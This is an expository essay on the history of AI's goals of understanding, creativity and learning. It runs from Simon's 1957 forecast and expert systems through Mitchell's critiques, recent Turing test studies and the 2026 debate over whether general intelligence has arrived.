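# AI's Long-Range Goals of Understanding, Creativity and Learning: Progress, Forecasts and Public Expectations

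## The goals of understanding, creativity and learning, and the claim that they were long-range

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds programs for tasks that require intelligence when people do them, such as proving a theorem, translating a text or diagnosing a disease. Most of these programs have been narrow. A chess program, for example, can't translate a text. But researchers have always wanted broader programs too, ones that understand what they deal with, come up with ideas and learn from experience. They have disagreed since the 1950s about how far off such programs are.

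Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist now at the Santa Fe Institute, put the cautious position in a few sentences in 1985, five years before she finished her doctorate. Her subject was the treatment of AI in the popular press. The field's goals, she wrote, were programs that behave in truly intelligent and creative ways, that understand and learn, and that perhaps even feel. She called these goals "valid but long-range" and expected slow progress toward them. Magazines and salesmen were meanwhile promising so much that real advances might end up looking trivial beside the promises. (A year earlier Bolter (1984) had remarked that many laymen believed artificial intelligence had already arrived.)

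The essay appeared in the magazine *Popular Computing*. Mitchell's list of publications dates it to January 1985, while a later excerpt credits page 23 of the March issue. In the passage, she did not say how many years "long-range" meant or how to test whether a program can "understand", so anyone checking her judgement has to decide both. Feeling is best treated separately, because it is a question about consciousness and a program might conceivably meet the other aims without it.

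### What Simon counted as thinking, learning and creating

The opposite claim was already 28 years old by 1985. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that the world now contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He said their abilities would grow rapidly until, "in a visible future", they could handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Simon had prepared the talk with Allen Newell of the RAND Corporation, and they published it the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

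Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Simon's examples at length. They were modest, and Simon warned that there were still very few of them. One program had learned to tell two printed characters apart. Another designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, and a computer at the University of Illinois composed music. His main example was the Logic Theorist, which he and Newell had written with J. C. Shaw to find proofs in elementary logic. Simon said it did the "creative" work of a scientist looking for a proof, though he put the word in quotation marks.

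In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) describe giving the Logic Theorist the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and then the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter to prove, one after another. It proved 38, about half of them in less than a minute each.

The program searched selectively, mostly backwards from the goal. To prove a statement B, it looked through its memory for a known theorem of the form "A implies B". If it found one, A became the new problem. Asked to prove "p implies p", it first looked for a similar theorem that it could turn into the goal by substituting variables, and found none. Working backwards then left it trying to prove p by itself, which is a dead end. Later it found the stored theorem "p implies (p or p)", which left only "(p or p) implies p"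 to prove. That is an axiom, so the proof was complete. Newell and colleagues estimated that their best exhaustive search would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the program proved in minutes.

They also held that the program learned. They defined learning as any more or less lasting change in a system's response to the same stimulus, and the Logic Theorist qualified because it stored each theorem it proved and could use it in later proofs. The program proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with all the earlier theorems in memory, failed with none of them, and succeeded in fifteen minutes when the experimenters put back a single helpful one. But it could not acquire new methods or form new concepts, and its makers conceded that it was "primarily a performance machine".

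Mitchell probably didn't count theorem provers or chess programs as learning or creating. When she wrote, theorem provers had existed for almost three decades and inexpensive machines played good chess, yet she still considered programs that learn and create far off. She and Simon therefore disagreed partly about what those words mean. Simon was right in 1957 if storing a proved theorem is learning and finding a proof by clever search is creation, but wrong if learning means getting better at new kinds of problem and creation means more than searching within rules set by someone else.

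Even with the terms agreed, Simon and Mitchell disagree on a question of fact that evidence can bear on. Both put machines with the full range of the human mind in the future, but Simon expected rapid progress toward them and Mitchell expected slow progress. Muehlhauser (2016), in an Open Philanthropy Project study of old AI forecasts, points out that Simon gave no explicit date for the full range, although he did predict some narrower feats within ten years. Those dated predictions were quickly criticized. In *Letter to the Editor*, Simon and Newell (1958) replied to the mathematician Richard Bellman, who by their summary thought the predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist.

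### The aims in the Dartmouth proposal

Learning and creativity were goals of artificial intelligence before it was an established field. In August 1955, four researchers proposed a two-month study of "artificial intelligence", then a new name, at Dartmouth College the following summer. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) was based on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every aspect of learning, and every other feature of intelligence, so precisely that a machine can simulate it. Its seven topics included the use of language, the forming of abstractions from sensory data, self-improvement and creativity. The researchers suggested that creative thinking might differ from merely competent thinking by including some randomness guided by intuition, an idea they called attractive but clearly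 incomplete.

The Dartmouth proposal has no heading for understanding; language and abstraction come closest. McCarthy and colleagues thought that ten well-chosen people could make a significant advance on at least one of the problems in a summer. They saw the main obstacle as not knowing how to write the programs, rather than the speed or memory of the machines.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, is more critical of the document. She describes the name as a marketing term from its first use, one that grouped a diverse set of problems, appealed to a funder and kept the project apart from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. That would explain why the list is so mixed, but the items on it still have substance. Whether a machine can form an abstraction, for example, is a fair question whatever the field is called.

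### How an expert system works and how a language model works

The commercial AI of the 1980s was the expert system, a program of hand-written if-then rules that its builders took from human specialists. A well-known early example is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* gives the form of each rule as "if A and B, then C". The program reasoned by linking rules together. With the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", it could work forward from the known fact A to B and then C. But MYCIN mostly worked backward. To test whether C was true, it searched for a rule that concluded C and found one that required B. It then searched for a rule that concluded B, found one that required A, and prompted the doctor for information about A. Because medical evidence is seldom conclusive, each rule could also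 carry a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 for the strength of the inference.

Such programs could save companies money. The Digital Equipment Corporation used one called R1 to configure orders for new computers, and Muehlhauser quotes an estimate that by 1986 it was saving the company $40 million a year. But a person had to find and write down every rule. The program could not handle cases the rules didn't cover, and use alone did not improve it. Schank and Owens (1987), in *Ten Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, attributed the brittleness of many systems to how sparsely they represented the world. Since the state of the art had these limits, it is easy to see why someone in 1985 would call understanding and learning distant goals.

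A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, gets its knowledge in a different way. It is a neural network: a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Developers collect an enormous body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a run of tokens and gives a probability for every token that might come next. The training software then looks at the token that did come next and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made it more probable. In symbols, training lowers the average of

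−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the actual next token and p is the probability that the network gave it. The quantity is 0 if the network was certain and right. With natural logarithms it is about 0.7 if the network gave the right token even odds, and about 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred.

The network learns rules of grammar and facts about infections to the extent that they help with prediction. Nobody writes them in, and no single parameter holds any one of them. A comparison of AI eras in Communications of the ACM describes this as the main technical difference. People once formulated the rules and coded the knowledge explicitly, whereas a modern system trains itself on a large amount of data and its knowledge is spread across the connection weights (the parameters).

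In a second phase, developers usually train the model by reward. People, other models or automatic checks (such as running a program's tests) score the model's answers, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. This matters for the argument about what language models can be, because the model no longer purely imitates text once some of its habits come from success at tasks.

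A trained model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. The software runs the network on the user's text, called the prompt, picks a next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A model can still improve within a single prompt. If the prompt defines an invented word, the model can use it correctly a line later, which researchers call in-context learning. Because the parameters have not changed, a new conversation starts without the word. Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a browser or a command line. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the prompt, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished or abandoned.

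### Working definitions

Understanding here means having a usable world model of a subject, an internal representation of how it works, and being able to use it to answer, predict or act correctly in new cases. Schank and Owens give the examples "John took a bus to New York," "John took an aspirin" and "John took Mary to the party." "Took" describes a different action in each sentence, and readers tell them apart by common sense, the everyday knowledge about objects, people and situations that adults rarely state. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees and varies by subject. Some critics would ask for more, such as contact with actual buses and aspirins, and the definition leaves open whether text alone can be enough.

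A creative program produces something both new and valuable, but its work may be new only to the program itself. The theorems that the Logic Theorist proved, for example, had been in print for over forty years. Creativity also comes in degrees, and two people who disagree about whether machines are creative may have different levels in mind. Schank and Owens put an animal that finds another way to its food when the usual route is blocked at the lowest level. They rank using a plan from one area of life to reach a goal in another higher, and they put new frameworks such as Newtonian mechanics or perspective drawing at the top.

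Learning means lasting improvement through experience, including improvement on tasks that differ from the ones practised. The 1958 definition was broader, and a change for the worse would also count under it. Newell and colleagues did see why improvement on new tasks matters. The theorems their program stored helped it with new problems, whereas storing whole proofs would only have let it repeat old work faster. A language model improves in training and, temporarily, within a prompt, whereas an employee can keep getting better at a job over a year. Researchers call the machine counterpart continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after training, without the loss of older skills.

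### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about these goals often shift between asking whether a machine shows an ability at all, whether it does so the way people do, and whether it does so reliably enough to use. A machine can meet one of these standards and not another. By 1987 the best chess machines played at a world-class level, but Schank and Owens found them unsatisfying because the machines did not remember their games or study their defeats. R1 was reliable enough to save a company millions, but that was no reason to think it understood computers.

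The comparison with people is relevant even though, as Schank and Owens remark, nobody would build a calculating machine that counts on its fingers. The human mind is the one case of broad intelligence that everyone accepts, and its methods may be part of the reason people cope with situations they have never met. A program that reaches the same answers by another method may fail where a person would not, so it has to be tested. Inferring ability from reliability is a more obvious mistake. A system that makes an absurd error may still understand something, and one brilliant answer doesn't prove that later answers will be right.

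There are now three competing views. The first is that the goals are still far off because current systems, however well they score, lack things that people have, such as lasting learning. The second is that the goals are near or already reached, and that the work these systems do proves it. The third is that programs trained on text cannot reach the goals, especially understanding, because skill with words is not a grasp of what the words are about. Defenders of the second view mostly judge the systems by their results. Defenders of the other two more often ask how the systems produce those results, and those who think the goals are far off also question the systems' reliability.

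## The case that these goals are far off

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers who thought understanding and learning were far off mostly based their case on programs that had failed, including their own. They could explain where a program broke down and why a larger version would too. More recently, Mitchell has added the argument that people keep misjudging what a machine's success proves. Training on large amounts of data has overcome some of the old obstacles but has made much less progress on others.

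### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more requests for AI funding, so it asked an outsider, the Cambridge applied mathematician James Lighthill, to assess the field. After two months of reading and consulting researchers, Lighthill (1973) reported in *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* that there were respectable results in automation for particular jobs and in computer models of the nervous system. He was much more critical of the work on robots and general problem solvers that supposedly joined these two areas. The general-purpose program, the field's most coveted goal, seemed to him "as remote as ever".

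Lighthill blamed one thing above all, the combinatorial explosion: the number of ways to combine items grows explosively as the items increase. Take a program that has 35 options at each step, about as many as a chess player has in a typical position, and must look ten steps ahead. The number of possible sequences is

35¹⁰ ≈ 2.76 × 10¹⁵,

or about 2.8 quadrillion. A computer that checks a million sequences a second needs 87 years to get through them. Faster hardware helps less than one might expect, because every two extra steps multiply the work by 35 × 35 = 1,225. In the same 87 years, a computer a thousand times as fast would look not quite two steps further ahead.

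The usual way to limit the search was to use a heuristic, a rule of thumb that discards most options without examining them. If it keeps 3 of the 35, ten steps leave only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. Lighthill objected that the rules of thumb came from people. The best chess programs of 1972 scored each position with a formula that their builders had based on human chess knowledge. The programs played like good club players and lost easily to masters, and Lighthill credited the people who wrote the formula with whatever intelligence the programs showed.

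John McCarthy, one of the four researchers behind the Dartmouth proposal, thought Lighthill had missed the real problem, which was finding ways to represent knowledge of the world inside a program. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, he replied that the field had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had heuristics to reduce it. But he was hardly more optimistic than Lighthill about dates. He thought master-level chess would probably have to wait until programs could use general patterns of pieces, and he declined to guess when that would be.

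Chess programs reached champion level largely through faster search. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by examining some 200 million positions a second and scoring them with a formula that people had worked out. Lighthill's objection held until 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules, played millions of games against itself and learned its own way of scoring positions. It beat the leading conventional program while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. The combinatorial explosion is in principle worse for a language model, which may have a hundred thousand tokens to choose from at each step, but training usually puts most of the probability on a handful of them.

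The number of possible branches still grows as fast as it did in 1973, but programs now learn which ones to follow from data or practice instead of relying on a programmer's judgement. Search still takes a lot of computation where good answers are rare and there is no quick way to measure whether a program is getting closer to one.

### Knowledge that people had to write in

Lighthill had also noticed that programs did well only when their builders put in a great deal of detailed knowledge about one subject. Roger Schank's group at Yale found out how much labour that took when it tried to turn its prototypes into products. In *Where's the AI?*, Schank (1991) recalls FRUMP, a program that skimmed news stories for the gist. In 1978 it covered about fifty subjects and succeeded on roughly three quarters of the stories on them. Its Defense Department sponsor wanted to use it, so the laboratory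 hired people to add more knowledge. After a year of this, the program was only slightly more robust.

FRUMP's commercial descendant, ATRANS, read only messages about international bank transfers. It worked, and banks used it, but it took about thirty person-years on top of the earlier research. Schank thought its programmers could fairly have complained that they had come to do AI and were spending their time on the abbreviations of bank names.

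Schank had the same doubt about the most admired language program of the period, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which took typed commands in English and moved blocks around on a simulated tabletop. Lighthill praised the work warmly but expected the method to fail on any much wider subject. Schank said SHRDLU handled 31 sentences, and that a programmer could fake that in a day by matching 31 strings to 31 responses, so the interesting question was whether the method would scale up. In his experience, a program that handles fifty real examples is more than ten times the size of one that handles five.

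Training on large datasets removed most of this obstacle. Mitchell said in February 2026 on WBUR's radio series *Brainwaves* that programming knowledge in by hand had been very unsuccessful, which is why today's systems learn from data. A language model learns the abbreviations of banks because they occur in its training text. The remaining gap is knowledge that few people have written down, such as how a particular office handles exceptions in practice.

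### Brittleness and unstated common sense

*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1983) described another weakness of expert systems, brittleness. A brittle program is hard to extend beyond what its designers had in mind, and it usually doesn't detect when a problem is beyond its limits. McCarthy's example was MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections. Used as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists. But if a doctor told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. MYCIN had rules about bacteria and antibiotics but no representation of illness or death. Given a bacterium that scientists had identified after MYCIN was completed, it printed "unrecognized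 response".

The missing knowledge was so ordinary that nobody had thought to write it down. McCarthy pointed out that if he knocked over the glass of water on his podium, everyone present would know the water would spill within a fraction of a second and wouldn't splash ten feet. They wouldn't get this from the equations of fluid flow. He also imagined hiring someone to build a bird cage. If it came without a top, a judge would let him refuse to pay. If it had a top and he refused to pay in full because his bird was a penguin, the judge would side with the builder, because a customer has to mention that a bird can't fly.

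Standard logic handles such cases badly because adding a premise never cancels a conclusion, while people constantly drop conclusions when they learn more. A person who hears that McCarthy has a car may decide to ask him for a ride, drop the idea on hearing that the car is in the repair shop, and take it up again on hearing that it will be ready in half an hour. McCarthy proposed circumscription, a formal rule for jumping to conclusions by assuming that a property holds of as few things as the known facts allow. Under this rule, a program can conclude that camels don't fly because nothing in its database implies that they do, and a programmer can add a flying camel later without deleting anything. McCarthy still considered common sense the key problem facing the field and thought researchers understood it only very partially.

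Language models handle examples like these without any such rules. A current chatbot will recommend fluids first for cholera and can explain why a penguin's cage needs no roof, because its training text reflects much of the common sense of the people who wrote it. For common sense that people can test in words, training has removed most of the obstacle McCarthy described, but it has done less for the kind needed to catch the glass. Whether the right answers amount to understanding is a separate dispute.

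AI systems are now brittle in different ways. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) described how neural networks rely on shortcuts, statistical patterns in the training data that give correct answers for the wrong reasons. A program might learn that one sentence follows from another whenever they share most of their words. It would then accept "the doctor paid the actor" as a consequence of "the doctor was paid by the actor". Mitchell also noted that tiny changes to an input, invisible or irrelevant to people, can cause a network to make errors.

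She wrote before the first popular chatbots, and models have since become reliable at far more tasks. But their limits are harder to find than those of an expert system. An engineer could read MYCIN's rules and see what they covered. A language model tends to answer just as fluently when a task is beyond its limits, and its developers can't find those limits by reading its parameters.

### Programs that did not learn

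In *The Current State Of AI*, Schank (1983) described the worst defect of AI programs as their failure to learn. Almost none of the programs his group had written at Yale changed with experience. A program might seem to understand a story in a sophisticated way, yet it could read the same story three times in a row without getting bored or even noticing. He concluded that a program that doesn't learn "is no AI program at all", and admitted that this definition excluded most people in the field. Eight years later, in *Where's the AI?*, he still held that by this standard nobody had yet done any AI, though there had been some interesting attempts.

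McCarthy's more technical diagnosis was that before a program can learn a behaviour, it must be able to represent the change internally, and that a small change in behaviour should need only a small change in the representation. Programs of his day did not work this way. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s learned by adjusting numbers in its formula for scoring positions, but some good play depended on recognising a certain kind of situation, which no setting of those few numbers could represent. McCarthy compared the existing ways of modifying programs to "education by brain surgery".

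Large neural networks come close to meeting his condition, using the method he had found too limited. Like Samuel's program, they learn by adjusting numbers, but they have billions of them, enough for some combination to represent a strategic situation or the tone of a letter. Each training step changes the numbers slightly, and the behaviour usually changes slightly too.

So learning as such is no longer an obstacle, but the second half of Schank's test is still a problem. A language model given the same story three times in one prompt can remark on the repetition. Using the model doesn't change its parameters, though, so it can't notice repetition across separate conversations unless the surrounding software has saved a record. Training has done little to solve the problem of learning on the job, or continual learning, that Schank raised.

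### Waiting for new ideas

McCarthy attributed the field's difficulties to a lack of fundamental ideas. In *AI Needs More Emphasis on Basic Research* (1983), written while he was president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, he argued that reaching human-level AI would require "fundamental conceptual advances". Larger collections of rules might be useful, but neither they nor faster algorithms for problems that people already knew how to state would be enough. In an undated memorandum, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, he guessed that the job was about as hard as using DNA to create an artificial animal that has specified properties and breeds true. Nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan to reach human-level AI by a given date.

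If progress depends on an idea that nobody has had, the goals are not necessarily far off, since the idea may come next year or not for centuries. McCarthy's later lecture slides give the wait as "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years."

Schank worried that hardly anyone was looking for the ideas. In 1983 he compared the fashion for expert systems to his student days in linguistics, when people could earn a doctorate by applying the latest theory of grammar to one more language. He thought people should treat an expert system for producing paint as applied AI. Researchers were neglecting the harder scientific problem of getting such a system to change its rules when those rules failed. McCarthy also blamed the American funding agencies, which had demanded short-term practical results in the early 1970s. On a 1984 conference panel, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues,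 1985), Schank called science the least appealing job on the market.

McCarthy wrote in his slides that computers a thousand times as fast, more hand-written axioms or bigger neural networks would not be enough to reach human level. Bigger networks have since achieved far more than most of his readers would have expected, though they also needed new ideas. These included the transformer, a network design from 2017 that underlies nearly all current language models, and methods of training first on raw text and then by reward. A follower of McCarthy could count these as the missing advances, but he was looking for an explicit theory of how to express common sense and reason with it. The systems became capable without one, which has damaged the 1980s case more than anything else. Schank's fear about business also looks weaker, because researchers at Google developed the transformer and commercial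 money has paid for most of the work since.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

When Mitchell returned to the subject in 2021, deep learning had replaced hand-written rules, but she thought the overconfidence remained. She traced it to four fallacies.

One mistake is to treat every narrow success as progress toward general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Mitchell's examples were Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which people had hailed as steps toward something much larger. She was right about Deep Blue, whose methods were of little use outside games like chess.

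GPT-3 is a harder case for her argument. Within a few years, developers had enlarged networks of the same general kind and trained them further, producing systems that write software and prove new theorems, so in hindsight GPT-3 was a step toward those systems. Her point about inference still holds, because no one could tell from GPT-3's scores in 2020 how far that line of work would go, and no one can tell from a high score on a new test today how much is left.

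Another fallacy is to assume that what people find easy must be easy for machines. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This observation is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that a billion years of evolution shaped how people see and move, so they do both superbly without noticing the work, while deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top. Even a mental task that takes less than a second can involve a great deal of unconscious work. Mitchell therefore distrusts a rule of thumb from the deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who said in 2016 that AI could probably soon automate any mental task a typical person can do in that time.

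The problem with the paradox is that tasks that were hard for machines keep becoming easier. Lighthill called machine translation the most notorious disappointment of all, but in 2021 Mitchell listed it among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines. She listed conversation among the hardest, but within two years chatbots were conversing with millions of people. The supply of training data probably explains these reversals better than evolution does, because people have left an enormous written record of translation and conversation but hardly any record of how they use their fingertips.

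Both explanations imply that robots should struggle, and the paradox has held up best in robotics. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but years after the 2020 date carmakers had announced for self-driving cars. Housekeeping robots, also on Mitchell's list of overdue promises, lag much further behind what language models can do with text.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott named the next fallacy, "wishful mnemonics", in 1976. He complained that programmers who call the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND mislead everyone, themselves first, about what it does. He suggested they call it G0034 and see whether they could still convince anybody that it understood something. Mitchell finds wishful mnemonics all over modern AI, starting with machine "learning". Benchmarks have them too. By 2021 programs had outscored people on tests with names like "reading comprehension"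 and "general language understanding", and news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The tests measured only narrow versions of those abilities, and many allowed shortcuts.

McDermott's warning is about words, so no later system can refute it. Current systems do fare better on his test, though. If a system called G0034 repairs unfamiliar software and the software then runs, that result doesn't depend on the system's name. The warning now applies most clearly to "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The label encourages people to assume that these steps show how the model reached its answer, which needs evidence.

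The remaining fallacy Mitchell describes is that intelligence is all in the brain. Newell and Simon held that a physical symbol system, something much like a digital computer, has everything that general intelligence requires. Neural-network researchers gave up the symbols but mostly kept the assumption that a body is unnecessary. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, suggested that understanding documents at a human level would probably take a network with trillions of connections, like the brain, and was confident that hardware engineers would provide it. Mitchell counters with research on embodied cognition, the theory that human concepts depend on perception, action and emotion. Neuroscientists have found that the brain structures behind thought are extensively linked to those for sensing and moving. Everyday language also supports the theory, as when people say they "grasp" an argument.

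This evidence is about human minds and doesn't show that every intelligent system must work like one. Language models do a great deal of abstract work without bodies, so the claim that general intelligence needs a body looks weaker than it did in 2021. Its defenders can answer that the models rely on text written by people with bodies, which leads into the argument that text alone can't supply meaning. The claim is stronger for physical tasks.

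Mitchell also suspects that emotions, desires and a sense of self can't be separated from intelligence. Lighthill made a similar point half a century earlier, writing that people with strong intellects but weak emotional drives and relationships are ineffective in the world because they can't see which problems are the right ones. Neither shows that the same must hold for a machine, which can get its problems from people.

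### Physical and social knowledge

In the February 2026 WBUR interview, Mitchell granted that people also predict words and are good at guessing how a friend's sentence will end. But she said much more than that goes on in a human brain, and she thought that what language models do is very different from human thinking. She described their training as nothing but next-word prediction, leaving out the phase in which developers train models with rewards.

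Mitchell's 2021 paper is more specific about what people have besides prediction. Infants have basic knowledge, perhaps innate, of space, time, causality, inanimate objects and other living agents. People also draw abstractions and analogies from experience, and they use all this to predict what will happen around them and decide what to do. Mitchell wrote that no one yet knew how to capture such knowledge or abilities in machines.

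That sentence is now too strong for situations that a user can describe in writing, as the penguin's cage shows. It is closer to the truth for a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. The robot has to judge how objects will move and what the people around it are about to do, with no time for anyone to explain. Mitchell advised studying how young children develop these abilities. Alan Turing suggested much the same in 1950, when he asked why nobody tried to write a program that simulates a child's mind instead of an adult's.

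## The case that these goals are near or already reached

Turing was more willing than McCarthy to name a date. His 1950 paper also supplied the main argument of people who think the goals are near or already reached, that we should judge machines by the same evidence we use to judge each other. They also complain that critics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. They point out that more computation has repeatedly overcome obstacles that seemed to need new theory, and they expect AI to speed up the remaining progress by helping to build its successors.

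### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In the later standard version, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the person.

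Contestants type their answers so that the interrogator can't judge them by voice or looks. The interrogator can ask about anything, and Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum 34957 + 70764. The answer he imagines for the sum comes after half a minute and is wrong by 100.

Turing trusted the imitation game because he saw no fair reason to ask more of a machine than of a person. Nobody has direct access to anyone else's thoughts, so people go by conversation and behaviour, and adopt what he called the "polite convention that everyone thinks". An oral examiner does much the same when checking whether a student understands a subject or has only memorised it.

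In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes) of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. The computer would therefore win at least 30% of its games. He also believed that by 2000 one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Computers took longer than he predicted to play the game that well, and people still disagree about whether machines think.

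### Models that passed as people

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) describe the most careful run of the game so far, with results first reported in March 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and an AI system for up to five minutes before choosing the human. Some language models received only basic instructions and background, while others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The study also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent.

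The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the AI system as the human, from 1,023 games in all.

| AI system | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
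| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A rate of 50% would mean that interrogators couldn't tell the AI from the human. They chose GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human much more often than that, so it seemed more human to them than the actual humans did. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama fell below 50%, but over both groups they still exceeded the 30% in Turing's forecast. ELIZA came within three points of 30% with the online workers, which suggests that Turing set the threshold too low.

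Jones and Bergen repeated the five-minute experiment with fifteen-minute games. GPT-5 with the persona won 59% of them, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. Judges in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) did no better than chance in Finnish either, though they played only 36 games. They were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Machines have been less convincing in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), participants judged the best talking systems to be human 38% of the time in English and 37% in Chinese, compared with 87% and 70% for real speakers.

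Interrogators made small talk in 61% of Jones and Bergen's games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and that the models won by making the mistakes a person would make. The result is strong evidence that a model can pass for a stranger in a short typed chat, but much weaker evidence of understanding, because few interrogators checked for it. An hour of questioning by a well-paid expert would test understanding better.

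### The look-up table

Some philosophers think no version of the game would be enough. Tim Maudlin gave the classic reason in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. A large enough look-up table could hold a good reply for every possible conversation, and a machine that merely looked up entries would pass without any intelligence of its own. Nobody could build the table. If the interrogator chooses from 10,000 words, the number of possible twenty-word messages is

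10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰,

which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. (Most of these messages are gibberish, but longer conversations more than make up for that.) Maudlin grants that the table is impossibly large and thinks it makes no difference. If an unintelligent system could behave that well even in principle, behaviour alone can't prove intelligence.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) suggests a way to rule out that a system is only looking up stored replies. It defines a system as knowing a subject if the number of independent outputs it can produce grows without limit as the subject grows, while the system stays the same size. A child who has learnt long addition can add numbers of any length with the same few rules, whereas a table of sums needs new entries for every extra digit. A language model has a fixed number of parameters but can handle far more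 conversations than they could store. It must therefore be doing something more general than looking up replies, though that alone doesn't settle whether to call it intelligence.

Maudlin's second point, which holds up, is that the strength of behavioural evidence depends on what else we know about its source. A glance is enough for a shopper to recognise fruit, unless she knows the shop also sells good imitations. Since engineers built language models to produce humanlike text, he thinks it reasonable to want more evidence from a model than from a person. That justifies stricter tests, but it doesn't show that a model could never pass them.

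### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks applied Turing's reasoning to current systems and concluded that, by reasonable standards, machines with general intelligence already exist.

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and require enough breadth and depth. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, quotes their explanation that breadth means abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks, and depth means strong performance in them. Chen and colleagues admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so they work from clear cases, such as people,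 who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

Erika Johnson, who summarised the commentary for UC San Diego, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest requires only adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people make. Chen and colleagues argued that the best models had reached the expert level, and that requiring more would disqualify nearly all people. Even Mitchell grants, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, that AI systems have helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, so it no longer seems safe to assume that the highest level is out of reach.

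They also reject three other requirements for intelligence. They argue that false statements needn't disqualify a model, because people also misremember things and state them confidently. A system that only answers questions can still be intelligent, as the Oracle of Delphi would have been if its answers were accurate. They see no need for a body that can move, since Stephen Hawking was intelligent and could hardly move.

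The Hawking example is the weakest of these. Daniel Story pointed out in the Daily Nous discussion that some human cognitive tasks involve movement, so it is odd to define general intelligence by human tasks and then dismiss movement as a human bias. Will Conner added that a body may matter because it lets a creature adapt to constant feedback from its surroundings. Hawking got plenty of this feedback, whereas a chatbot gets very little and an agent gets some from its tools.

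*Turing cycles* (2026) makes a simpler objection, that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Many definitions of the second term require human-level performance across a wide range of work, whereas a system can be generally intelligent by Chen and colleagues' standard and still be bad at many jobs.

Salvaggio argues that the whole method is circular. He says Turing proposed to look for signs of thought, but the AI industry now uses language to forge them, so the same signs are used to build a system and to evaluate it. This is a good objection to the Turing test, because a model can learn to sound like a nineteen-year-old from the way nineteen-year-olds write, and the interrogator then checks how it sounds.

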